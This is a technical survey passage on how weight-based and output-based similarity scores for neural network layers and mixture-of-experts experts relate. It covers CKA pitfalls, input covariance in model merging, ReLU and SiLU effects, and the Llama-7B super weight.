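Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, examined a problem with CKA that more data does not fix. They copied a set of activations and moved some of the points in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. They proved that as this distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit that is usually low. In one test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved the second cube away from the first. CKA between the original and shifted sets dropped below 0.2, although the points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another.

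Davari and colleagues took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and showed that moving the activations for just one picture far enough greatly lowers the CKA score. Outliers can also raise the score, and they cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large image networks to a few dominant images. In a language model, a few tokens with very large outputs could dominate the tables in the same way, so it is worth recomputing CKA without them.

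Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its predictions. They could make all its layers score as similar or all as different, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree. Ordinary training doesn't aim to change these scores, and the researchers acknowledge that such transformations may never arise in many applications. But the experiment shows that we can't infer a network's behaviour directly from its CKA scores.

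A similarity score can also fail in the opposite way, by barely changing when information is lost. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) resampled the features of an image network, which destroyed information. A direct measure of the resulting error rose from 0 to 0.236, but CKA fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9980. Shuffled data scored about 0.07, so a shortage of samples did not cause the high scores. The resampling changed every feature slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact.

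A score's name is not enough to identify it either. Hua and colleagues call their redundancy measure linear CKA, but their formula compares two d × d tables, which record how each expert's output coordinates vary together, instead of two T × T tables of tokens. Shuffling the tokens for one expert would leave this score unchanged. In the example with the shared constant, if a(x) and b(x) spread evenly over the same directions, the score approaches 1 as the number of tokens grows, while true CKA approaches 0. Their score measures whether two experts write into the same directions, but not whether they do so on the same tokens.

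### Which tokens to average over

Every score also depends on which tokens enter the average. One option is to send all tokens through all experts, as Lo and colleagues did, so that every pair of experts is scored on the same inputs and the scores for different pairs are comparable. Omi and colleagues did this with 4 million tokens, which took 3.6 to 4.9 times as much computation as running the models normally.

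Most of those outputs, however, never occur in normal use. In a layer that sends each token to eight of 128 experts, an expert handles on average one token in 16. Suppose the outputs of two experts have a cosine of 0.1 on the tokens routed to expert 1 and 0.9 on all other tokens. The average over all tokens is 0.85, but that would not justify replacing expert 1 with expert 2. Training adjusts an expert only on the tokens it receives, so its outputs on other tokens are a by-product.

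Restricting the average to tokens that the router sends to both experts avoids this problem but leaves little data. If the router used all pairs equally often, a given pair would share one token in 28 in Mixtral and about one in 290 in a layer that uses eight of 128 experts per token. These tokens are also an unrepresentative sample, because the router gave both experts high scores on them.

The most relevant test of whether expert 2 could replace expert 1 compares their outputs on the tokens that the router sends to expert 1. Expert 2 might imitate expert 1 well on those tokens, even if expert 1 imitates expert 2 badly on the tokens sent to expert 2. A single similarity score per pair, such as a cosine between weights, cannot capture this asymmetry.

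### Similar layers from dissimilar experts

Even a well-chosen score for two experts doesn't settle how similar two layer outputs are, because the layer adds together the outputs of several experts. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* tested six settings, merging specialised versions of DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3-MoE in two ways each. Between 26.5% and 54.3% of the expert selections in the merged models differed from those in the specialised source model.

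For a sample of 727 changed selections, the study held the token's vector and the merged model's experts fixed and varied only the selection and its weights. The best match between swapped experts had an average cosine of 0.041 to 0.096, while the mixtures (the layer's weighted sums) averaged 0.896 to 0.976. In all 727 cases, the mixtures were more alike than the best-matching pair of swapped experts.

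Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose all experts' outputs are perpendicular, equally long and equally weighted. If two selections of eight experts share seven, the cosine between the mixtures is 7/8, or 0.875, even though the two experts that differ have perpendicular outputs. If those two experts contribute vectors a third as long as the others, the cosine rises to 0.98. When the study replaced only the selected expert with the lowest router score, the mixtures had average cosines of 0.951 to 0.990. Xia and colleagues found that experts with low router weights also tend to produce shorter outputs in the two models they examined, which would make such swaps matter even less.

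To separate this effect from real redundancy, the study compared each changed selection with 32 random substitutes with the same overlap and the same set of router weights. The substitutes already reached average cosines of 0.748 to 0.855. The study attributes the remaining gap of 0.112 to 0.147 to redundancy between mixtures.

Some of that gap could arise because the control also assigned the weights to experts at random. Suppose a mixture has two unrelated experts, A with weight 0.7 and B with 0.3, and B is replaced with another unrelated expert, C. If A keeps its weight, as in the real swap, the cosine between the old and new mixtures is 0.84. If C gets the 0.7 and A the 0.3, it is 0.36. A random assignment would average 0.60, so the real swap would score 0.24 higher than its control even though no two experts were alike. A control that kept the weights of the shared experts in place would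 show how much redundancy remains.

Experts with similar outputs can also produce very different layer outputs. If expert A outputs (10, 1) and expert B outputs (−10, 1), their sum is (0, 2). Replacing A with an expert that outputs (10, −2) changes the sum to (0, −1), which points the opposite way, even though the new expert's output has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with A's. The large first components cancel in both sums, leaving only the small second components.

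The cosine between mixtures ignores length, and it describes one layer's output before the model adds it to the token's existing vector. That vector is the same for both mixtures, so it acts like the shared constant in the earlier example. If two perpendicular mixtures of squared length 1 are each added to the same vector of squared length 4, perpendicular to both, the totals have a cosine of 0.8. Comparing token vectors after a layer can therefore make almost any two experts look interchangeable.

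The study therefore also measured task accuracy. Restoring the source model's expert selections throughout the merged models did not reliably improve it. The test could detect damage to routing. When the study scrambled the router's scores in four of OLMoE's 16 layers, restoring the original selections recovered 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points of accuracy. With all 16 layers scrambled, restoring them recovered 26.6 to 32.8 points.

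## How the inputs decide whether weights and outputs agree

Any output score can change with the tokens it is averaged over. For a linear map (a matrix with no activation function), an exact formula describes this dependence and shows when the cosine between weights will match the cosine between outputs. A whole expert isn't linear, because of its SiLU activation, but its gate and up matrices each multiply the token's vector directly, so the formula holds exactly for their outputs.

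### A formula for linear maps

Suppose W₁ and W₂ receive the same input x. The dot product of their outputs is

(W₁x)·(W₂x) = tr(W₁ xxᵀ W₂ᵀ)

where xxᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of x, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The weights are the same for every token, so averaging over tokens changes only the middle part:

average of (W₁x)·(W₂x) = tr(W₁ΣW₂ᵀ)

The input second-moment matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the input coordinates. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j. This average is far from zero if the two coordinates tend to be large together.

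Setting W₂ equal to W₁ gives the average squared length of one map's output. Dividing by these lengths turns the average dot product into a score between −1 and 1, the output alignment:

tr(W₁ΣW₂ᵀ) / √(tr(W₁ΣW₁ᵀ) × tr(W₂ΣW₂ᵀ))

The cosine of the flattened weights is the same expression without Σ. The two scores therefore agree whenever Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all input coordinates have the same average square and no two are correlated.

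No other Σ makes the scores agree for every pair of matrices. Two one-row matrices, one with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the other with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, have a weight cosine of 0. Their output alignment must then also be 0, so the entry of Σ for i and j must be 0. A row with 1 in both positions and a row with 1 in position i and −1 in position j also have a weight cosine of 0, but their output alignment is 0 only if coordinates i and j have the same average square. Some pairs still agree under any Σ. Identical matrices, for example, always score 1 on both measures.

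Output alignment differs slightly from the mean per-token cosine, because tokens with larger output vectors count for more. It equals the cosine between two vectors, each made by joining one map's outputs for all tokens. *InstructMoLE* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to compare the experts of an image generator. Each expert is a product of two thin matrices with no activation in between, so the formula covers the whole expert. The paper points out that the experts' outputs don't behave like random high-dimensional vectors, because all experts share the same Σ. On 1,190 image-editing instructions, the most similar pair of experts scored 0.960. Training with a penalty on similar outputs lowered this to 0.477.

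### Two examples with numbers

In the first example, Σ is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but for a typical input, (10, 1), they give outputs of 11 and 9. The average product of the outputs is 100 − 1 = 99 and the average square of each is 101, so the output alignment is 99/101, or about 0.98. The alignment is high because the weights differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly affects the outputs.

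In the second example, the weights are nearly the same but the outputs are nearly opposite. Σ is diag(1, 10,000), and the weight vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.99/1.01, or 0.98. For a typical input, (1, 100), the outputs are 11 and −9. The average product of the outputs is 1 − 100 = −99, and the output alignment is −99/101, or −0.98.

Each output in these examples is a single number, so the cosine for any one token is either 1 or −1. If the inputs in the first example follow a bell curve, the mean per-token cosine is 0.87 instead of 0.98, but it still disagrees with the weight cosine.

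How far the scores can differ depends on the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the average squares of the input along its principal directions. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If two sets of weights have a cosine of 0, Wielandt's inequality limits the size of their output alignment to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). With κ = 100 the limit is 0.98, which the first example reaches. The limit falls to 0.33 with κ = 2 and 0.05 with κ = 1.1. A weight cosine is therefore a good guide to linear outputs when the eigenvalues are nearly equal.

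The output alignment of two random matrices averages 0 under any Σ, but uneven inputs increase its spread. For matrices with m rows, the spread is about 1/√(mr), where r is the effective number of input directions, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). For a DeepSeekMoE gate matrix with perfectly even inputs, r is 2,048 and the spread is 0.0006, the same as for the weight cosine. If a single direction accounts for nearly all of the input, r is close to 1, the spread is 0.027, and the output alignment measures only how the two matrices respond to that direction.

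### How uneven the inputs of language models are

According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components account for 50–90% of the activation variance in the middle layers of some language models, while in others it takes hundreds of components at every depth. The models whose variance is concentrated in a few components are the ones with very large activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the largest activations reach about 8,000, whereas in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B they grow gradually to only 30–40 in the final layers.

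Σ can be quite uneven even when hundreds of components account for most of the sum of its eigenvalues. Suppose that 400 of 4,096 directions share 90% of that sum equally and the other 3,696 share the rest equally. The strong directions then have eigenvalues about 80 times those of the weak ones, close to the ratio in the first example.

Much of the extreme concentration comes from massive activations, which are enormous values that appear on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a single such token can raise the share of the strongest direction, even if the other tokens' vectors are perpendicular to it. For instance, if one token's vector has length 100 and 999 others have length 1, the direction of the long vector carries at least about 91% of the total squared length. This direction also seems to depend more on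 the model than on the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the massive activation's vector in Qwen3-4B stayed nearly the same across tasks, inputs and later layers.

These figures don't carry over directly to experts. Most language models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the feed-forward block, so the one long vector among 1,000 then contributes about a thousandth of the total. But rescaling doesn't remove a coordinate that is large on most tokens, so the inputs to an expert can still be uneven. Each expert also has its own Σ, because the router sends each one a different selection of tokens.

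A single number for unevenness wouldn't be enough to correct a weight cosine. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore*, which depends on the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix but not on their directions. The covariance matrices diag(100, 1) and diag(1, 100) are equally uneven, but for the weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the first gives an output alignment of 0.9998 and the second gives 0. A correction needs the full covariance matrix Σ, which for Mixtral's 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million distinct entries per layer.

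### What Σ is worth in model merging

The clearest evidence that Σ matters in practice comes from merging fine-tuned copies of one model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Merging*, write the average squared error from using W in place of W₁ as

tr((W − W₁)Σ₁(W − W₁)ᵀ)

where Σ₁ comes from the first model's inputs. The same formula gives the error from replacing one expert's gate or up matrix with another's on the tokens that the router sends to the first expert. For two models, the W with the smallest total error is

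W = (W₁Σ₁ + W₂Σ₂)(Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹

RegMean, a merging method from 2023, measures Σ₁ and Σ₂ on text or images and applies this rule to each layer. Suppose the first model has weights (1, 0) and Σ₁ = diag(100, 1), and the second has weights (0, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 100). The rule gives (0.99, 0.99), because each model counts most on the coordinate where its own inputs are large. On a typical input to the first model, (10, 1), that model outputs 10, the merged weights give 10.9, and a plain average of the weights gives 5.5.

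Xu and colleagues show that plain averaging is the best choice if every model's Σ is the same multiple of the identity. This is also the condition under which weight cosine and output alignment always agree. Eliasof (2026) observes in *CrossMean* that most merging methods based on weights alone also treat all input directions the same way.

Ignoring Σ can make a merged model perform much worse. In *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026) merged seven versions of the language model T5-Large, each fine-tuned on a different multiple-choice task. Plain averaging scored 50.9%, slightly below the 51.3% of the model before fine-tuning. RegMean scored 80.8%, close to the 82.4% average of the separate fine-tuned models. Both methods combine the same weights layer by layer, and they differ mainly in that RegMean uses Σ.

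Merging early layers changes the inputs to later ones, so a Σ measured in the original models no longer describes the merged one. Eliasof merged the feed-forward layers of eight versions of the image classifier ViT-B/32. The merged model reached 76.7% with the original measurements, 79.2% when the inputs were measured again in the partly merged network, and 81.4% when each input in the merged network was paired with the corresponding input in the original model. On four language tasks with the text model BERT, measuring again lowered the score from 66.9 to 64.0, while pairing the inputs raised it to 72.0.

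The paired version applies to the down matrices of two experts, which receive different inputs because each expert computes its own hidden units. If h₁ and h₂ are those inputs and D₁ and D₂ are the matrices, the average dot product of the outputs is tr(D₁CD₂ᵀ), where C is the average of h₁h₂ᵀ. C pairs one expert's hidden units with the other's, and neither expert's own Σ determines it.

### Reading Σ from a change in weights

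If Σ could be calculated from weights, an analyst could correct a weight cosine without running the network. Hameed et al. and Xu et al. both propose such an estimate for fine-tuned models. They claim that ΔᵀΔ is approximately proportional to Σ, where Δ is a layer's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before.

For a single input x to a linear layer, the gradient of the error with respect to the weights is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The weight that links input coordinate j to output coordinate i therefore has the gradient gᵢxⱼ. If an input coordinate is always zero, training doesn't change its column of weights, but a large coordinate can change its column a lot.

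Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the average gradient times a learning rate. Δ is therefore a negative multiple of the sum of gxᵀ over all inputs and training steps. Multiplying Δᵀ by Δ pairs every term of that sum with every other, and each pair contributes

(g·g′) xx′ᵀ

where g and x come from one term and g′ and x′ from the other. When a term meets itself, the contribution is ‖g‖² xxᵀ. If only these contributions remained and ‖g‖² were unrelated to x, their sum would be proportional to the average of xxᵀ, which is Σ.

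For example, suppose training takes one step on the inputs (10, 0) and (0, 1), with output gradients of length 1. Σ is proportional to diag(100, 1). If the two gradients are perpendicular, ΔᵀΔ is also proportional to diag(100, 1), so the estimate matches Σ up to scale. If they are identical, ΔᵀΔ is proportional to a matrix with rows (100, 10) and (10, 1), which includes a correlation between the two coordinates that the inputs don't have.

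Hameed and colleagues, who call their method ACTMat, prove a bound on the angle between ΔᵀΔ and Σ at the end of training, treating each matrix as one long vector. The angle is at most the sum of three terms:

- The cross-term error comes from pairs of different inputs or different steps whose contributions don't cancel, as in the example with identical gradients.
- The correlation error arises when inputs with large gradients differ systematically from the rest. Inputs that the model already handles well have small gradients and barely count in ΔᵀΔ.
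- The drift error reflects changes in the layer's inputs during training.

The proof assumes gradient descent on the full dataset with a fixed learning rate. The experiments used small batches and AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these models and the argument relies more on the measurements.

Hameed and colleagues measured the three terms in every layer of ViT-B/16, an image classifier, after fine-tuning it on eight tasks. They describe all three as relatively small across layers and tasks, with drift the smallest. They also measured Σ on 300 samples, and its cosine similarity was consistently higher with the estimate than with the identity matrix.

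That comparison matters because a plain weight cosine implicitly uses the identity in place of Σ. But when Σ is uneven, it is easy to match Σ better than the identity does. The cosine between Σ and the identity is √(r/d), where d is the number of inputs and r is the effective number of directions. With 768 inputs and an r of 8, it is only 0.10.

Xu and colleagues reach nearly the same estimate from stronger assumptions. They treat each layer as a separate linear model with squared error. They also assume that the gradient that fine-tuning follows is close to zero at the starting weights. This gradient is the average of exᵀ over the task, where e is the layer's error. Taken literally, the assumption means that the starting weights need no first-order correction, so there is little reason for training to change them. In support, Xu and colleagues show that the entries of Δ are centred on zero.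 This is weak evidence, because a matrix's entries can average to zero without being close to zero, as in the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

### Merging with the estimate

Hameed and colleagues replaced the measured Σ in the RegMean rule with ΔᵀΔ. Their results let us compare ignoring Σ, measuring it and estimating it. The scores are percentages averaged over the tasks.

| Fine-tuned models | Plain average | Measured Σ | Estimated Σ | Separate models |
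|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, 7 tasks | 64.8 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| T5-Large, 7 tasks | 50.9 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 65.5 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B/16, 8 tasks | 72.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 94.6 |
| ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 79.3 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 3 skills | 49.4 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 54.1 |

The estimate recovers most of the gain from measuring Σ, and in four of the six rows it scores higher than the measured Σ. An estimate can't be more accurate than the quantity it estimates, so merging scores must depend on something besides the accuracy of Σ. This is clearest in the OLMo row, where measured statistics gave no gain over plain averaging and TSV, a merging method that doesn't use Σ, scored highest with 55.1.

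The measured scores also depend on implementation details. In some image models, the usual code for recording a layer's inputs misses part of the attention layers. Fixing this raised RegMean's score on ViT-B/16 from 83.1% to 87.6%. Without the fix, the estimate would have appeared to beat measurement by 6.4 points instead of 1.9.

Measurement did better by 0.8 to 3.9 points in all five tests with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by restricting Δ to a product of two thin matrices. This is probably because Δ had a rank of at most 16 in these tests, so ΔᵀΔ is zero in all but at most 16 input directions, however large the inputs are in the others.

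On seven language tasks with GPT-2, Xu and colleagues report scores of 74.1 for their full method, 68.8 for RegMean and 56.1 for plain averaging. The estimate alone scored 68.7, almost the same as RegMean, and additional steps produced the rest of the gain. One of these steps scales the estimates for different tasks to the same total size when fine-tuning has changed some models much more than others. On RoBERTa-Large, another language model, this step alone raised the score from 80.1 to 88.0. The unknown scale of the estimate is therefore a problem for merging, but it would not affect a similarity score, because any constant that multiplies Σ cancels in the output alignment.

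*Reforge* (Li, Han et al., 2026) compared ΔᵀΔ with measured input statistics in ViT-B/32. The 32 strongest directions of ΔᵀΔ overlapped more with the strongest input directions than those of random matrices did. Using ΔᵀΔ to estimate Σ when refining a merge of 20 tasks raised accuracy from 77.6% to 81.5%, while using measured statistics raised it to 82.8%. Settings for both versions were chosen on held-out validation data, so the ΔᵀΔ version still needed data, although its estimate of Σ did not.

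All this evidence is weighted towards the strong input directions, but a similarity score may depend on the weak ones. Suppose the true Σ is diag(100, 1) and the estimate is diag(100, 10). The cosine between the two matrices is 0.996, which would count as excellent agreement. But for the weights (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), the true output alignment is 0 and the estimated one is −0.82. The angle between two matrices depends mostly on their largest entries, so a small angle doesn't guarantee an accurate similarity score.

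### Reading Σ from the finished weights

The Canonical Representation Hypothesis would make even the starting weights unnecessary. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose that in most hidden layers, training aligns the weights, activations and gradients with one another. On the input side of a layer, WᵀW, Σ and the second-moment matrix of the gradients with respect to the inputs would all be proportional. On the output side, the same would hold for WWᵀ and the corresponding two matrices for the outputs. Of these six pairwise relations, the one between WᵀW and Σ matters here.

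The proposed cause is a balance between weight decay and random variation in the gradients. Weight decay shrinks the weights at the same rate in every direction. The random variation enlarges them, mostly along directions in which the inputs are large, because each gradient has the form gxᵀ. Once the two effects balance, the weights should be largest in those directions.

The proof assumes that both W and WᵀW stop changing on average. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to satisfy together, because that would require updates with no random variation. They consider this a main reason the relations fail in practice, especially in early layers.

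The evidence is strongest for small networks and late layers. Agreement here is the correlation between the entries of two matrices, after scaling activations and gradients to unit length and subtracting the mean. In the final fully connected layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, the correlations exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer fully connected network, all six relations held well with strong weight decay.

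With weak weight decay, some of the relations broke down. The theory predicts that WᵀW will then stay close to the input gradients but not to Σ, so the relation an analyst would need is among the first to weaken. Ziyin and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters on web text, but they compared the activations of its attention heads with their gradients. They didn't compare the weights of its feed-forward blocks with their inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether WᵀW stays close to Σ in transformers.

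When the proportional relations fail, Ziyin and colleagues expect the matrices to be related by powers. The positive exponents they observed were nearly always between 1/3 and 3. Such a relation could show which input directions are strong, but not how strong. If WᵀW has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the ratio of Σ's eigenvalues would be 4.6 with an exponent of 1/3 and a million with an exponent of 3. For two weight vectors like those in the first example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the output alignment would be 0.65 in the first case and almost exactly 1 in the second.

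Ziyin and colleagues prove that if all six relations held exactly, Σ would have the same eigenvalue in every direction the layer uses and zero in all others, and the weights would also be zero in the unused directions. For two matrices with the same Σ, the weight cosine would then equal the output alignment, so no correction would be necessary. Layers in language models are unlikely to come close to this state because their activations are uneven.

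Even if the hypothesis were only partly true, it would affect how to interpret comparisons of WᵀW, which don't depend on neuron order. If WᵀW mostly reflects a layer's inputs, two experts that receive similar tokens will have similar WᵀW even if they process those tokens differently.

### Whether experts could use the estimate

Hameed and colleagues leave uses beyond merging to future work. None of these studies tests whether an estimated Σ brings the weight similarity of experts closer to their output similarity.

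The estimate from Δ has two problems for experts trained from scratch. Developers rarely publish the random starting weights. The inputs to each layer also change completely as the earlier layers learn, so the drift error, which was small in the fine-tuning experiments, could be large.

Upcycling offers better conditions because it starts all experts as copies of one trained feed-forward block and then trains them further, so the starting weights exist and may be public. Each expert's Δ would give an estimate of Σ for the tokens that the router sent to that expert, which is the Σ needed to predict the error from replacing it. Tokens with high router weights would count more in the estimate, because the router weight multiplies the gradient that reaches the expert. A token with a router weight of 0.5 would count 25 times as much as one with 0.1. This is the right weighting for a replacement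 test, since a higher router weight increases the squared error in the layer's output by the same factor. But upcycled models often train for much longer than ordinary fine-tuned ones, so their inputs have more time to drift.

A direct test would take little compute. For the gate and up matrices of an upcycled model, one could compute the output alignment of every pair of experts twice, once with the estimated Σ and once with a measured Σ, and check whether the first alignment predicts the second better than the plain weight cosine does.

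## What nonlinear activations change, and which inferences are safe

The formula with Σ covers an expert's gate and up matrices, but not the nonlinear steps that follow them. For simple inputs, we can calculate how these steps change similarity, starting with two ReLU neurons.

### Two ReLU neurons

Suppose two neurons output ReLU(w₁·x) and ReLU(w₂·x), and the angle between w₁ and w₂ is θ, so their weight cosine is cos θ. The inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. Averaged over these inputs,

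output cosine = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

with θ in radians. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived this arc-cosine formula for the reverse case, in which two inputs stay fixed and the average runs over random weights. The dot product w·x treats weights and inputs alike, so the result is the same with the roles swapped.

Perpendicular weights give an output cosine of 1/π, or 0.318, although the neurons have nothing in common. ReLU never produces a negative number, so the products of the two outputs cannot cancel. Subtracting each neuron's mean output first gives the centred correlation, which is 0 for perpendicular weights:

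(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ − 1) / (π − 1)

| Weight cosine | Output cosine | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both output scores rise steadily with the weight cosine. So with these inputs, ranking pairs of ReLU neurons by their weights gives the same order as ranking them by their outputs, though the numbers differ. The weaker reading of Lo and colleagues' claim therefore holds here.

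If the inputs are uneven but follow a bell curve centred on zero, the formula works with the output alignment in place of cos θ. In an earlier example, the weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) had a cosine of 0.98 but an output alignment of −0.98. With a ReLU after each neuron, the output cosine is about 0.001, because the two neurons rarely fire on the same input.

### Activations with a nonzero mean

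The output similarity of 0.318 between unrelated ReLU neurons is the square of the mean activation divided by the mean squared activation. The same ratio gives the baseline for any activation function. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from the output of ReLU brings its mean to zero for inputs of standard size, so the baseline also becomes zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, study how similar a wide network's outputs are for two different inputs when its weights are random and suitably scaled. Using an approximation that leaves out small effects of finite width, they prove that the outputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation is nonlinear and has a mean of zero for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The shifted ReLU and tanh meet this condition, but plain ReLU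 does not. With plain ReLU, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the cosine keeps rising towards 1. With the shifted ReLU, a cosine of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

The theorem shows that the choice of activation function alone can make raw similarity scores high or low before any training. It is about one network with two inputs, so it doesn't show how similar two networks are.

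SiLU has a smaller baseline than ReLU. It is 0.12 for gate values of typical size 1 and approaches 0.318 as the gate values grow, because SiLU then behaves more like ReLU. Multiplying by the up value can remove the baseline. With the same bell-curve inputs, the average of SiLU(g·x)(u·x) is half of g·u, so a neuron whose gate and up rows are perpendicular has a mean activation of zero. If each neuron's gate row were identical to its up row, with length 1, unrelated neurons would have a baseline of 0.21.

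Gating also lowers the similarity of neurons that are partly alike. Suppose two neurons' gate rows have a cosine of 0.5, as do their up rows, and both gate rows are perpendicular to both up rows. The SiLU values then have a cosine of about 0.52, and the up values 0.5. The two parts are independent, so the cosine of the complete activations is the product, 0.26. The activations of two plain ReLU neurons with the same weight cosine would have a cosine of 0.61. These figures change if the inputs have a nonzero mean, because the up values then no longer average to zero.

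### Two gated experts

Let aᵢ(x) = Act(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) be the activation of neuron i in the first expert and dᵢ its down column. Let bⱼ(x) and d′ⱼ be the same for neuron j in the second expert. Each output is a sum over neurons, so their dot product is a double sum:

Expert₁(x)·Expert₂(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(x) bⱼ(x) (dᵢ·d′ⱼ)

The down columns are the same for every token, so averaging over tokens affects only the product aᵢ(x)bⱼ(x). A pair of neurons therefore adds to the experts' similarity only if their down columns overlap and the product of their activations doesn't average to zero, which usually means that they fire on the same tokens. Two neurons that never fire together contribute nothing, even if their down columns are identical.

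For two Mixtral experts, the double sum has 14,336², or about 206 million, terms. Only 14,336 of them compare neurons in the same position, and matching the neurons changes which neurons are paired but not the number of these terms. The other terms can easily dominate the sum. Suppose two experts have 1,408 plain ReLU neurons each, with unrelated input weights and down columns of length 1. If every pair of down columns, within and between the experts, has a cosine of 0.05, the output alignment is 0.96. The activations are never negative, so nearly two million small overlaps add up instead of cancelling. If the activations were independent and had a mean of zero, as they roughly would with perpendicular gate and up rows, the same down columns would give an output alignment near 0.

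Two experts can also split the same computation among their neurons differently. Suppose a neuron in expert 1 has the down column (1, 1), and two neurons in expert 2 have the down columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). If all three neurons always have the same activation, the experts give identical outputs. One-to-one matching can pair expert 1's neuron with only one of the two in expert 2, and the cosine between the paired down columns is 0.71.

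### What close weights guarantee

For a linear map, the difference in weights limits the difference in outputs:

‖W₁x − W₂x‖ ≤ ‖W₁ − W₂‖ ‖x‖

Here ‖W₁ − W₂‖ can be either the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, or the length of the flattened matrix, which is never smaller. Unlike a comparison on sample text, the limit applies to every input, including a backdoor trigger that nobody has found.

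Distant weights, by contrast, don't show whether the outputs differ. Reordering an expert's neurons can lower the cosine similarity between its new and original weights to 0 without changing any output. Two matrices may also give the same outputs because they differ only in directions in which their inputs have no component. An analyst can infer close outputs from sufficiently close weights, or distant weights from very different outputs, but can't infer different outputs from distant weights, or close weights from similar outputs.

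To apply the limit to a cosine c, we first convert the cosine into a distance. If the two matrices have the same norm, ‖W₁ − W₂‖ is √(2 − 2c) times that norm. A cosine of 0.99 means a gap of 14% of the norm, 0.9 means 45%, 0.5 means 100% and 0.3 means 118%. Replacing a matrix with zeros also produces a gap of 100%, so the limit is as loose for a cosine of 0.5 as it is for a deleted matrix, and looser still for 0.3.

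Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 between weight matrices is a weak guarantee of similar outputs. The output of a random matrix with 2,048 inputs typically has length ‖W‖‖x‖/45, where ‖W‖ is the norm of the flattened matrix. At a cosine of 0.99, the gap between the matrices is 14% of that norm, which allows an error more than six times as long as the typical output. To keep the error below 10% of a typical output for every input, the cosine would have to be about 0.999998.

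The spectral norm of W₁ − W₂ is more useful when the difference spreads evenly over many directions. If two of DeepSeekMoE's 1,408 by 2,048 gate matrices had a cosine of 0.99 and their difference looked like random noise, the worst-case error would be about 31% of a typical output. Computing the spectral norm also requires no inputs, so it is a better choice than the cosine for anyone who wants a guarantee.

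A similar but looser limit holds for a whole gated expert. An error in the gate value is multiplied by the up value and vice versa, so the limit grows with ‖x‖² instead of ‖x‖. Rescaling the token vectors before the block at least stops ‖x‖ from growing without bound. The router has no such limit, because if two experts are almost tied for the last place in the top k, an arbitrarily small change in a router row can swap them and make the layer's output jump.

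### Single weights that ruin a model

Changing a single weight can severely damage a network's performance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one "super weight" in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero lowered accuracy only to 69.2% and raised perplexity only to 6.08, even though some of those weights were larger than the super weight.

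Removing the super weight would barely change the cosine similarity between the weights before and after. Its down-projection matrix has 45 million entries, so even if the super weight were 100 times the typical size of an entry, the two versions of the matrix would have a cosine of 0.9999 and differ by 1.5% of the norm.

The inequality still holds. Removing the weight in row j and column k changes output coordinate j by that weight times hidden activation k. In Llama-7B, this hidden activation is very large on some token, so the product is enormous. It creates a massive activation that persists through all later layers at the same position and size. Removing the super weight shrank this activation by 75%. Sun et al. had found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that such values can be 100,000 times larger than others and act like fixed bias terms.

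When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation where it first appears, accuracy recovered only to 50.1%, so the weight does not act only through that activation. Removing it also raised the probability Llama-7B gave to common tokens, about twofold for "the" and tenfold for a comma.

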